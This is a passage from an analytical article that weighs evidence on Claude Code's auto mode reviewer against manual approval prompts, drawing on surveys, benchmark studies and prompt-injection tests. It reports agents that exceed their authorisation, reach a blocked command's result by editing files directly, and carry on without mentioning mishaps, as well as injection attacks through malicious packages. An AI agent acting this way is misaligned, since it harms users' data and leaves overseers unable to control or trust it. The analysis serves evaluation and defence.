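The argument for fewer prompts, which OpenClaw also makes, is that people who are prompted often start approving without looking. Independent studies support the part about inattention.

In August and September, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers, most of whom used Claude Code. It found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Reviewing the code afterwards does not make up for approving actions carelessly, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code.

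Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The survey's sample was not representative, and the result does not show that awareness makes people careless. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, although the difference remained after the researchers accounted for frequency of use.

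Remembering users' past answers can reduce prompts, but it can also make an approval given out of fatigue permanent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and that permission systems should not treat them as settled preferences. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either used no-prompt mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command.

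Asking people to write their own rules may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules participants wrote in advance stopped less overreach than either prompts for each action or automated review. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

Reading an approval prompt carefully does not always help. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 97 of them about Claude Code. The user's review played a part in 105 cases. Actions were approved automatically in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. In one of the researchers' examples, an ordinary command to build a program also runs malicious code hidden in a component the program uses. The prompt shows the build command but not that the hidden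 code will read the user's login keys.

These reports run from February 2024 to March 2026, so nearly all of them predate auto mode and are evidence about the prompts and no-prompt modes it replaced. They also cannot show whether Claude Code was riskier than its rivals, since people will file more reports about a popular agent.

In Anthropic's own comparison of real sessions, auto mode did better than manual approval. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. But users had chosen their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which alone could produce such a gap.

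### What the reviewer misses

The reviewer looks much weaker when the user's request is ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks that had a clear goal but deliberately left out details such as exactly which files or services the task covered. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went too far.

Many of the actions never reached the reviewer, which was part of the problem. Edits to files inside the project skip review, and they made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing a file directly. Even among the actions it did review, the reviewer missed 70.3% of those it should have caught.

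*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Claude Code from the autumn on the same tasks. Its reviewer missed 13 of 24 unauthorized actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones. At those rates, the reviewer in the worked example would allow 1.08 harmful actions a day instead of 0.34, and block about 72 harmless ones instead of fewer than one.

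Those rates don't fairly describe ordinary work, because the tasks were designed to be ambiguous. They show how much the published 17% depends on what people ask for. The reviewers in other companies' agents did no better. Codex's reviewer missed 78 of 84 such actions, although it can also read the results of earlier commands.

Yang and colleagues traced most of the misses to a lack of information. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Across the three agents in the study, 132 of the 143 actions that went too far broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. An attentive user has an advantage because they know which files are theirs.

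When the researchers added a sentence stating what the agent could change, the Claude Code reviewer's miss rate on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate from 42% to 2%. When the agent had that sentence from the start, it proposed no actions that went beyond those limits. The researchers took the sentences from the test's answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct, whereas real users would leave things out.

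The 67% is higher than 13 of 24 because Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions to the reviewer again and got different answers. The reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of them on different occasions. A user who sees the reviewer block an action once therefore cannot rely on it to block it again.

Auto mode's protection against prompt injection is harder to judge. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to trick recent Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in no-prompt mode, so most of the protection comes from the models. The result therefore provides little evidence of how the reviewer would perform if an attack did fool the model.

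Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He pointed out that a project's instructions might tell the agent to run a malicious package that looks like part of the normal setup. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, worked 80% of the time.

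A weakness of this kind can affect every user because they all depend on much the same reviewer, whereas inattentive people make different mistakes. The failure is also easy to overlook, because an action the reviewer misses runs without a prompt that the user might remember later, and the agent may not mention it. In 68% of the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

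### Who gains from uninterrupted agents

Anthropic has a commercial interest in asking users less often. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reported that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic also told business customers that auto mode users submit about 25% more code changes, though busier programmers may have been more likely to adopt it.

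An agent that works overnight is easier to sell than one that stops after two minutes, and customers who pay by usage will spend more on it. Anthropic's rivals are also selling unattended agents. But when subscribers pay a fixed price, longer sessions use more of Anthropic's computing without bringing in more money, and Anthropic has stopped charging these subscribers for the reviewer's share. These incentives are a good reason to give weight to the independent tests, though they don't make Anthropic's own safety results wrong.

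Anthropic chose the customers featured in Vorwerck's article, so their enthusiasm for auto mode is unsurprising, but they still limited what it could do. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all coding but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's work. Evan Magnussen of the health company Garner Health set it not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto, who said "you're still responsible for what happens," switches it off for work on live systems and checks each action.

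Anthropic similarly recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Under the old default, that review happened unless the user turned it off. Now the user has to recognise that a session is high-stakes and change the mode before the agent acts.

This may be harder for people who are not programmers, and the October change to the other Claude apps probably affected them most. Anthropic has published results only for Claude Code, whose users can often restore earlier versions of their files.
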